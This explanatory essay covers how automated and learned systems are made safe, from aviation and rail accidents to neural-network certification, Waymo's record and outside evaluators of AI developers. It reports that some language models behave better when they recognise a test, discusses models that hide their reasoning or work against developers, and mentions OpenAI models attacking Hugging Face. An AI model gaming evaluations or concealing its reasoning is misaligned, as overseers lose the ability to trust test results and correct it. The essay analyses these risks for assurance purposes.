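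The second altimeter could have exposed the fault, and so could the sudden 2,000-foot drop in the reading, because no aircraft descends that far in an instant. Designers could have made the system compare the two altimeters and disconnect the autothrottle if they disagreed, much as the VC10's comparators disconnected a faulty autopilot. Instead, the autothrottle acted on one altimeter's reading, which left the pilots as the main defence.

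### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people may be a poor defence in such a situation. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must also step in when the automation fails. Stepping in tends to be the hardest part of the job, and the operator gets less practice at it because the machine does the routine work. People are also poor at watching for something that almost never happens. An automatic alarm can detect such events, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene so rarely.

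She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting its effects until it can no longer do so. This fits flight 1951 closely, because the autopilot kept the aircraft on its path by raising the nose while the speed fell. The engines' low thrust may not have looked strange at first either, because controllers had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway and it had to lose height. When the stall warning sounded, the pilots had to work out what was wrong and recover a slow aircraft close to the ground.

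*Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) reports that three pilots were in the cockpit. The captain was also instructing, the first officer was gaining experience of the route, and a safety pilot was observing. The safety pilot did not prevent the accident, and teaching may have drawn the captain's attention away from the instruments.

Bainbridge's argument does not fully explain the accident. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the Dutch investigators described a "convergence of circumstances" and criticised the crew for missing or dismissing signs that they should abandon the approach. Checking airspeed is a basic task that pilots perform often, so lack of practice is a less plausible reason for neglecting it than the difficulty of monitoring a system that usually works.

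The train operators at Rosslyn did take over successfully. They could see the danger ahead, and one simple action put their trains in a safe state. Designers who rely on human takeover can try to make failures obvious and the correct response simple, as they were at Rosslyn. If they cannot, they need to show that a person will have enough time and practice to carry out a harder response.

### Were few of them coding errors?

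Most of these failures had several causes, so choosing a main one requires judgement:

| Failure | Main cause | What else contributed | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka, 1993 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Washington, 2009 | Poor maintenance | A false signal that resembled a real one; human takeover too late | The improved circuit test |
| Turkish Airlines, 2009 | A single source of data | Human takeover too late | Comparing the two altimeters |
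| Munich, 2011 | Wrong assumption about the environment: an undisturbed beam | Human takeover too late | Restrictions on other aircraft |
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 (probable) | Wrong requirement: a missing rule in the software specification | A sensor signal the programmers did not know about | Repeating the leg test |
| Schiaparelli, 2016 | Wrong assumption about the environment: a steadier parachute | A single source for the lander's angle | Rejecting a negative height |

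None of the five explained failures came mainly from a programmer failing to follow a correct specification, and neither did the loss of Ariane 501. Mars Polar Lander is the most debatable case, because one more line of code would have prevented the probable fault, but the programmers' specification did not include the rule that line would have enforced. Schiaparelli's software did contain a sign error, but it came from an incomplete requirement and made no difference to the crash. The Remote Agent deadlock was a programming error, but it did no damage.

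This is weak evidence about accidents in general. The five are well-documented cases that illustrate different causes, not a random sample. Even a random sample of five without a coding error would show with 95% confidence only that coding errors cause less than about 45% of such accidents, by the same calculation as for failure-free tests.

Testing also affects which errors remain to cause accidents. Engineers who test a program against its specification tend to find and correct departures from it before anyone depends on the program. Remote Agent's team fixed hundreds of bugs before its flight. But a mistake in the specification can pass the same tests. The accidents therefore don't show that programmers rarely make dangerous mistakes, or that engineers could safely check code less carefully, but they do suggest that better validation would have helped more than additional verification,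 especially for the two Mars landers.

### How often do such systems fail?

Judging whether automation is more dangerous than the people it replaces requires the number of journeys or landings as well as a list of accidents. No reliable worldwide accident rate seems to exist for unattended metros or automatic landings.

Even deciding which accidents to count is difficult. The Washington trains had operators aboard, so their collision does not belong in a rate for unattended metros. The Osaka and Yokohama accidents do, if the rate includes small automated trains as well as full-sized metros. The Munich aircraft was landing automatically, but nobody was hurt. Flight 1951 crashed during an automated approach, before the landing began, so its nine deaths count only if the definition includes approaches as well as landings.

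A fair comparison would also separate the effect of automation from the effects of other differences. Many unattended lines are newer than lines with drivers and have platform doors, which prevent people from falling onto the track whether or not the train has a driver. Automatic landings take place with trained crews at equipped airports, often under special restrictions. A lower accident rate would show that the whole arrangement was safer, but not how much of the improvement came from the automatic controller.

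### Projects that nobody came to trust

Histories of automation tend to describe systems that entered service or failed spectacularly. Engineers who abandon a project during testing have less reason to publish a detailed account, and officials usually don't investigate unless there is an accident. Without these accounts, it is hard to judge the methods that successful projects used.

Suppose 20 projects increased their systems' authority in steps. Sponsors abandoned ten, and nine of the other ten became safe services. A historian who studied only systems in service would find a success rate of 90%, but only 45% of the projects that tried the method succeeded. Projects that did not use it might have done equally well.

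Gradual approval can work as intended and still end in an abandoned project, because the tests may show that the system is dangerous. Projects also end for other reasons, as Buran did partly because the Soviet Union collapsed and funds were lacking. A fair test of gradual approval would compare all the projects that attempted it, including the reasons they stopped, with similar projects that did not attempt it.

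Near-misses can also go unrecorded. After the first near-collision at Rosslyn, the train's operator reported only a problem with speed commands. About an hour and a half after the incidents, an engineer discussing a different fault overheard someone mention a train's emergency braking in the tunnel. He asked for the data, and he and his colleagues discovered that the track circuit had failed to detect a train.

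## Can a learned component be specified, proved and certified?

In most of the accidents just described, the software did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong or incomplete. With a learned component, engineers may be unable to write a complete specification at all, in which case several of the usual checks against it stop being informative.

### Writing down a pedestrian

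The Victoria line's engineers could write down the correct response to every signal. Nobody can write an equally complete specification for recognising a pedestrian, because no list of shapes and colours includes every person and excludes every statue and poster.

Engineers can still require a detector to find, say, 99.9% of pedestrians within 50 metres. But if one pedestrian in 2,000 is pushing a bicycle, a detector that misses all the people pushing bicycles can find 99.95% of pedestrians and pass. The engineers could add a separate requirement for people with bicycles, but only if they think of that case.

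EASA (2026) acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of learned systems, and that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and training. If the training examples include no pedestrians in snow, the gap resembles the missing rule in Mars Polar Lander's software requirements, except that a reviewer has to notice what is missing from perhaps a million images.

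### Tracing and coverage

The tracing that DO-178 requires lets an engineer find the line of code that makes an autopilot begin its flare at 15 metres. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that this fails for machine learning because the machine produces the detailed design, and engineers cannot trace that design directly to the system's intended function. If a network fails to detect a runway, the reason lies somewhere in thousands or millions of numbers, none of which has its own requirement.

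The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) observes that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of the design. The designer of a learned system may be unable to do so, which makes responsibility harder to exercise. The FAA still holds the developer responsible, and warns against describing learned systems as if they were people, because this blurs who is accountable.

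Developers can instead trace which data, settings and training run produced each version of a model. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at aircraft and avionics manufacturers, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that such records help to find the cause of an anomaly. If a detector fails at dusk, the records might show that few of its training images were taken at dusk. This is less useful than finding a faulty line of code, because adding images of dusk may not cure the fault, and retraining may also change how the detector behaves at noon.

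Test coverage, a measure of how much of a program the tests have run, loses more of its value. In ordinary software, a line that no test has reached may reveal a situation nobody considered, such as a failed altimeter. But a neural network performs essentially the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single test can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A stricter measure could count the different patterns of artificial neurons switched on and off. A network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ of these patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so no set of tests could cover more than a tiny fraction.

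### When a model can recognise a test

Statistical testing does not require readable logic. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 independent test images without a mistake support an error rate of at most one in 1,000, whether people wrote the program or it was learned from data. But the test images must resemble those the system will process in use, and the system must behave the same way in use as in testing.

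Engineers can make the test images more like those the system will see in use by collecting them from other airports, seasons and cameras. They could usually assume that a system would behave the same way in tests and in use unless someone was cheating. In 2015, for example, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that engineers had deliberately written to detect emissions tests and clean the exhaust fully only during them.

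A learned model may behave differently under test even if nobody programmed it to. AI developers and outside evaluators have reported that some large language models can often distinguish a test from real use, and that some behave better when they do. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in one real task out of 100, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see one mistake per 1,000 tests. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise, but no closer to the true rate.

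This evidence comes from large general-purpose models. It is less worrying for a small network that only locates runways, because its training does not reward distinguishing a test from a real flight.

### Passing bounds through two neurons

A formal proof can cover every input in a range, including those that nobody thought to test. Engineers using the B method proved properties of a program as they developed it, whereas engineers working with a neural network usually train it first and then try to prove properties of the trained network.

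Each neuron in a simple network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results. If the total is negative, it outputs zero. Suppose a tiny network decides whether an aircraft should turn to avoid another. Its inputs are the closing speed, x, between 1 and 2, and the distance, y, between 0 and 1, both in convenient units. It has two neurons:

n₁ = max(0, 2x − y)

n₂ = max(0, x + y − 2).

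The network recommends a turn if n₁ − 2n₂ is greater than zero. The engineers want to prove that it recommends a turn for every x and y in these ranges.

They begin by passing bounds through the layer. The smallest value of 2x − y is 1 and the largest is 4, so n₁ lies between 1 and 4. The value of x + y − 2 lies between −1 and 1, so n₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least

1 − 2 × 1 = −1.

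This does not prove the property, because it leaves open the possibility of a negative output, but it does not disprove it either. An output of −1 would require n₁ to be at its lowest, which happens only when x is 1, and n₂ to be at its highest, which happens only when x is 2. The calculation included this impossible combination because it treated the neurons separately, without accounting for their shared inputs.

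The engineers can recover this information by splitting the problem according to whether the second neuron is on:

- If x + y is 2 or less, n₂ is zero. The output equals n₁, which is at least 1.
- If x + y is more than 2, the output is (2x − y) − 2(x + y − 2) = 4 − 3y. This is also at least 1, because y is at most 1.

The network therefore recommends a turn throughout the range. Splitting into cases gives this precision, but each neuron whose state is uncertain can double the number of cases. Practical tools use bounds to settle as many neurons as they can, and split only when necessary.

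### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known proofs of this kind concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, whose systems look up their advice in data calculated in advance. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, these data are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. One solution is to train neural networks to reproduce the data in less space.

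*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 such networks of 300 neurons each. Each network received the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with the speeds of both aircraft, and advised either no action or a gentle or strong turn to the left or right. For most of the networks, the paper proved that the advice would never be "no action" if another aircraft was directly ahead, approaching and within a certain range of distances.

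The proofs took hours or days of computing, and some attempts ran out of time. One search instead found a mistake that ordinary tests could easily have missed. If the other aircraft was far above or below and the previous advice had been a gentle left turn, the network was supposed to repeat that advice or call for no action, but for at least one input it did neither.

Tools have since improved greatly. The leading ones solve most of the standard ACAS Xu problems in seconds, and researchers have used them on image networks with millions of parameters. But the properties they prove about images are usually modest. A typical proof covers a single photograph, showing that the network will still classify it as a runway if the brightness of each pixel changes by up to 1%.

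Size is only part of the remaining difficulty, because some inputs are also hard to specify. Engineers could describe "directly ahead and approaching" as a range of angles and speeds, but they cannot describe "every image of a runway" as a range of pixel values. ACAS Xu also had the unusual advantage of an original table that supplied the intended advice for the networks to reproduce. Networks alone lose some of that information, but Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design, called Safety Net, that keeps the compressed data correct and still saves memory.

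Even a successful proof leaves gaps like those on Paris's line 14. A proof about one piece of advice does not show that two aircraft following a series of such advice will avoid a collision. Many tools also treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can make a network violate a property that a tool has supposedly proved.

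### Learning assurance

Europe's regulator calls its approach learning assurance. Developers must take planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process, until the component performs as required and handles new inputs and small disturbances. This moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and training.

For a runway detector, the developers would first define the conditions in which the network has to work, such as ranges of height, distance, light and weather, and how often each occurs. These definitions need more detail than the aircraft's operating limits, because the developers use them to judge whether the images are complete and representative. They then label and check the images, and keep the final test images separate from the training images. After training, they fix the network's weights and show that it performs no worse once converted to run on the aircraft's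 computer. Finally, they test it and estimate how well it will perform on new images.

That estimate is the hardest part. EASA asks for measurable limits on how much performance may change with new data, but Werner and colleagues note that the agency does not specify tools or methods for meeting its objectives. Their framework, which they tried on a collision-avoidance system, covers only some of the objectives and is not enough for a complete safety argument.

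The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, describe a small Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial. The pilot makes the decision, so the function falls under Level D, for software whose failure would have minor consequences. Collins described the network and its operating conditions, data and training, and supplied test results. The FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy its existing rules.

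The Collins network replaced a conventional algorithm that needed more computing. As with the ACAS Xu networks, engineers already knew how to do the calculation, so they had a reference for the right answer. Approving such a network is useful experience, but it does not show how to approve one that recognises pedestrians.

Both regulators also distinguish a model that stays fixed in service from one that keeps learning. According to the FAA roadmap, as quoted by Urban Air Mobility News, a developer may use flight data to train an improved version, but each new version must go through safety assurance again. Buran's programmers similarly repeated every level of testing after a correction. This is more burdensome for a neural network because retraining can change every number in it, so engineers cannot easily limit their checks to the part that changed.

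### Which uses remain excluded?

None of this had become a finished set of rules by late 2026. EASA published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

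The joint SAE-EUROCAE standard is also late. The committee began work in 2019, and a ballot that closed in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The FAA's roadmap is a plan, not a rule. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report published in June 2026, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify these systems, though its research ended in 2024.

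| | What it covers | What it leaves out for now |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's 2025 proposal | Systems that assist people or work with them | The most critical functions, learning in service, reinforcement learning and generative AI |
| SAE-EUROCAE draft | Models trained on labelled examples before use, up to Level C | Levels A and B, learning in service and reinforcement learning |
| FAA roadmap | Case-by-case approval, starting with low-risk uses | Learning in service, at least for the first approvals |

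Reinforcement learning, which appears twice in the table, trains a system by rewarding good results instead of showing it correct answers. EASA has begun to address it in a draft guidance paper. The paper also explores advanced automation, in which the person responsible may be elsewhere or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments on the draft closed on 12 August. The paper prepares for future approvals but does not authorise any.

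Levels A and B cover software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Under the draft standard, a learned runway detector could not be the only system guiding an airliner to touchdown in fog. The next section covers whether it could do so alongside a conventional backup.

The committee presents its limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit is also close to the point beyond which collecting enough direct evidence becomes impractical. The FAA allows "major" failures, which correspond to Level C, at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. By the 3/p rule, supporting that rate takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate in one year. For "hazardous" failures, at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same fleet would need a century.

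Regulators could in principle judge a component only by its behaviour and its effect on safety, regardless of how engineers built it. This would be reasonable for a system that suggests a cruising altitude, but at Level A nobody could observe enough of the component's behaviour to rely on that evidence alone.

Pilots' unions want a stricter rule. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association says that systems nobody can understand are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and insists that people remain the sole decision-makers. Its members have jobs to protect, as London's train drivers did, but their objection to such systems doesn't depend on that. It is harder to decide whether people need to understand every component or only to know that something else will catch its mistakes.

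### Cheaper proofs for ordinary software

While regulators were working on learned components, software engineers began using AI to reduce the work of proving things about conventional code. Such proofs have usually required scarce specialists. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), by the developers of the programming language Dafny, gives the example of CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, whose proofs are eight times as long as the program. Proving the seL4 operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. That is roughly four hours per line, about a third of the 13 hours per line that engineers spent on SACEM, Paris's train protection software.

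In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) predicted that AI would change these costs. He argues that it hardly matters if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, trustworthy program checks each proof and rejects the invalid ones. RATP's separate proof checker did much the same.

The programming language Dafny comes with a tool that finds many proofs automatically. When it can't find one, programmers have to add hints, such as a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats. Most programmers have never learned the logic this takes, so Dafny's developers proposed dafny-annotator, which uses a language model to add the hints.

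A proof covers only the property that engineers chose to prove. The seL4 proof showed that the kernel's code matches a detailed description of what it should do. A proof that a program never crashes covers less, since the program can still give wrong answers.

As proofs take less work, the specification therefore becomes relatively more important. Suppose a specification requires a program to return a list of trains in order of distance. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an AI system could correctly prove this. Someone has to notice that the specification should also require every train to be on the list. RATP's validation team found problems in line 14's specifications that a faster proof tool would not have found.

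These proofs concern the ordinary code around a learned model. In an aircraft with a learned runway detector, they could cover the program that reads the camera, passes the image to the network, checks that the answer arrived in the right format and disconnects the autopilot if it did not. Engineers could then rule out many faults in that code and concentrate on the network and its data. They would still need other evidence that the network does not mistake a taxiway for the runway.

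## Can backups, limits on use and gradual release carry over to learned systems?

Engineers who cannot prove that a network will never mistake a taxiway for a runway can still limit the harm when it does. The older projects did this with backups, operating limits and gradual increases in authority, none of which requires understanding how the controller reaches its decisions. But each method depends on conditions that some learned systems lack, such as a place to stop or enough time to check a plan.

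### A plain controller in reserve

In runtime assurance, simple software takes over from a complicated controller before the controller can do harm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. A learned controller drives, and a monitor repeatedly checks that the vehicle can still reach safety. If the vehicle is about to lose that ability, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over. London Transport separated driving from train protection for much the same reason.

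Suppose a learned controller drives a small car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and the plain controller can only brake. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 6 metres per second squared. To stop, the car needs

0.3 × 15 + 15²/(2 × 6) ≈ 23.3 metres.

A monitor that waited until an obstacle was 23.3 metres away could act too late, because it checks only at intervals, say ten times a second. Imagine that it finds an obstacle at 24 metres and lets the learned controller continue, which then accelerates at 3 metres per second squared. By the next check, the car has covered 1.5 metres and is doing 15.3 metres per second, so it needs 24.1 metres to stop. It has only 22.5, and hits the obstacle at about 16 km/h. The monitor therefore has to allow for the worst that the learned controller could do before the next check, and hand over when the obstacle is

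1.5 + 24.1 = 25.6 metres away.

Engineers can prove that this rule works without knowing anything about the learned controller except how hard it can make the car accelerate. The proof still holds after they retrain the controller, so they don't have to check the whole network again.

It does depend on the road, however. If rain halves the car's deceleration, a car that starts to brake 25.6 metres from an obstacle hits it at about 36 km/h. A monitor set for wet roads would have to act at 45 metres, and on dry roads it would often interrupt a controller that was driving safely. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes existing designs as overly conservative but still able in principle to let the vehicle become unsafe.

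Researchers have tried to reduce the needless interruptions. Miller and colleagues used machine learning to find better switching rules for simulated aircraft, and report that their method can still guarantee safety. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that a learned switching rule consistently outperformed one designed by engineers in a flight simulator. But this puts learning in the part of the system that was supposed to be simple, so the learned rule needs a guarantee like the one Miller and colleagues offer. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) instead lets the main controller leave the region in which the backup can guarantee safety, but only if the controller first shows that its plan is safe. This makes the backup easier to design but requires the main controller to compute more while the vehicle is moving.

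The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. If it relies on the same learned detector as the main controller, both will miss any pedestrian the detector misses. A laser scanner can measure the distance to anything solid without identifying it, but the car may then brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

Runtime assurance fails when nobody can define the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. A shop could stop a customer-service model from refunding more than £50, but it has no comparable rule for misleading advice. Runtime assurance also fails when the backup controller has no safe state to aim for. A learned runway detector could guide an airliner for most of an approach, because a conventional autopilot could fly a go-around if the detector's position looked wrong. In the last seconds of a landing in thick fog, however, the backup might have to finish the landing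 itself. It could do so only if the airport had a good enough radio beam, in which case the airline would gain little from the learned detector.

For vehicles that can stop, this is probably the older practice that carries over best, provided that the monitor has its own reliable sensors.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Two learned models can back each other up only if they seldom fail together. Knight and Leveson showed that separately written programs often do fail together. Language models may do so even more often, since their developers train them on much of the same text.

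*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

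At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which model to believe. All 15 were wrong on the other 1.6%, or about one question in 60. If each had been right only half the time but had failed independently, all 15 would have been wrong on about one question in 33,000.

Forecasting gives a similar picture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they rise and fall together. If three forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

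(1 + 2r)/3.

If the errors of three forecasts are unrelated, their average has a third of the variance of a single forecast. With a correlation of 0.77, the average has 85% of that variance, so consulting two more models reduces it little. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, which would leave 40 to 53%. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research on other questions, and some events may have surprised everyone.

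Choosing more accurate models may not make their errors less alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, so that accurate models would not seem alike just because both were usually right. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or basic design. Accurate models may agree more because some wrong answers are nearly right, and those models are more likely to choose them.

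Engineers could at least look for pairs of models whose errors overlap less. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) asks each model each question five times and counts how often two models give the same wrong answer. It compares this with the agreement expected from the question itself, estimated from the other models. This helps to tell whether two models share errors because they are alike or because the question is misleading.

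These results concern exam questions and forecasts, not camera images or steering. Voting can still reduce errors, as it did for the coding agents in Ron and colleagues' experiment. But it would be a mistake to multiply two language models' failure rates as if they were independent, or to treat the models' agreement as strong evidence. Their disagreement is more useful, provided the system can stop and ask a person. The same caution applies when one model checks another's work, because a checker that makes the same mistake will approve it.

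### A route planned by a language model

People can also check a learned system's plan before a machine carries it out. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's rover Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes planned by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic (JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026).

Rover planners normally study images and place waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions. For these drives, Claude placed the waypoints using orbital images and slope data. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that JPL's engineers also gave Claude what they had learned from years of driving rovers. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, reviewed and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

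The engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the rover. They checked more than 500,000 variables to see where the rover would go, what hazards it would meet and whether the commands suited its software. They also reviewed the routes and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, photographs taken from the ground showed sand ripples more clearly than the orbital images Claude had used, so they adjusted the path. JPL describes the route as created without the input of human planners, but that can only be true of Claude's version before this review.

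The simulation could predict how the rover would move over the ground in its model, but it could not reveal hazards that the model left out, such as the sand ripples. Sand can end a mission, as it did for the rover Spirit, which got stuck in 2009 and never moved again. Perseverance also had its own navigation software to help it steer around obstacles between waypoints.

Two successful drives are very little evidence about Claude, because they rule out only a failure probability above 78%. JPL's confidence came mainly from the checks, which it already used every day on routes planned by people. Such checks work if there is time to make them, the simulation is realistic and the vehicle can wait safely. A parked rover meets these conditions, but a car in traffic can't wait for engineers to review its next turn.

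Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect to halve their planning time. But this brings back Bainbridge's problem, because people who rarely find a mistake may stop looking carefully. For slow decisions like these, it is still practical for engineers to use an uncertified model and check its plans.

### Waymo's stages and its record

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, and for years its cars carried safety drivers who could take over. In 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, where the weather is usually dry. It later expanded to other cities. Its cars rely heavily on learned software, but Waymo restricts where they can go, and remote staff can give a car information in unusual situations. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police in its first million miles without a driver.

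By the end of June 2026, the total was 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres). Waymo compares its crashes on ordinary streets with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published figures.

| Crashes causing | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
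| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| An airbag to open in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Waymo produced this analysis itself, using crash reports that the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires. It publishes the data for others to check, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers. The comparison adjusts for some parts of a city being more dangerous than others, but not for the time of day. The human figures include drunk drivers and older cars, so beating them doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober person in a new car.

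These differences could change the size of the advantage but probably don't explain all of it. Three serious crashes are few enough that the count could be below the true average by chance. Even at the upper 95% limit of about eight, that average would be less than a seventh of the human figure.

Much less is known about deaths. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By the 3/p rule, showing that driverless cars are no worse would take

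3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, 32 times Waymo's total.

Waymo has almost reached the lower figure, but in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the statistics include deaths regardless of fault, and one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes.

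The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had problems in November 2026. *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (The Machine Record) reports that California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after three of them separately drove into closed construction zones. Another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic. Days later Waymo recalled its software to correct how the cars handle closed lanes and police directing traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars affected at 4,488, the entire fleet. A good record on city streets could not have revealed the closed-lane problem, which Waymo said had caused no collisions or injuries.

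An earlier correction may not have worked. *NHTSA opened a recall query*, from The Machine Record, reports that Waymo finished installing software in November 2025 to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update. Cars continued to pass school buses, though the count alone doesn't show that the rate stayed the same, because Waymo was also driving many more miles. A programmer can add a rule to stop for school buses in one line, but the car also has to recognise the bus and its signals from every angle and in any light.

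Operating limits and gradual release carry over fairly well to robotaxis. Waymo controls where its cars go, and California could take them off freeways without shutting down the whole service. But these controls depend on someone noticing near-misses and violations before a crash happens, which Washington's metro failed to do.

### Safety cases and outside assessors

General-purpose models have no physical measure of success, such as landing on a runway or stopping within a set distance. Their developers have therefore adopted the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo also prepares one for its cars. An assessor can examine each claim and its evidence, even if nobody can express the overall risk as a number.

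OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has invited Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, to assess four such claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them. In plainer words, they are:

- Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it into doing so.
- It has not tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using it.
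- Its reasoning would give it away if it tried.

These four claims could share a cause of failure, so they may protect less than four independent layers would. A model that recognised tests and hid its reasoning could produce reassuring evidence for the last three. Training records are a better check on such a model, because they do not depend on how it behaves when people are watching.

Outside reviewers have already found weaknesses in such arguments. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument and unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more favourable,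 finding the evidence generally clear. Unlike the FAA, METR could not withhold approval.

Outside testers have often seen a model only shortly before its release, and on the developer's terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late for some dangers. It cites an incident in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The problem arose much earlier in development.

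*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Its six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

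The team is more independent than the FAA's designees in one respect, since manufacturers pay the designees' salaries. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, METR needs Anthropic's permission. Outside testing is still voluntary. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute.

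OpenAI followed a month later with narrower arrangements, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out:

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, over four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of its models |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests, over six weeks |
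| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

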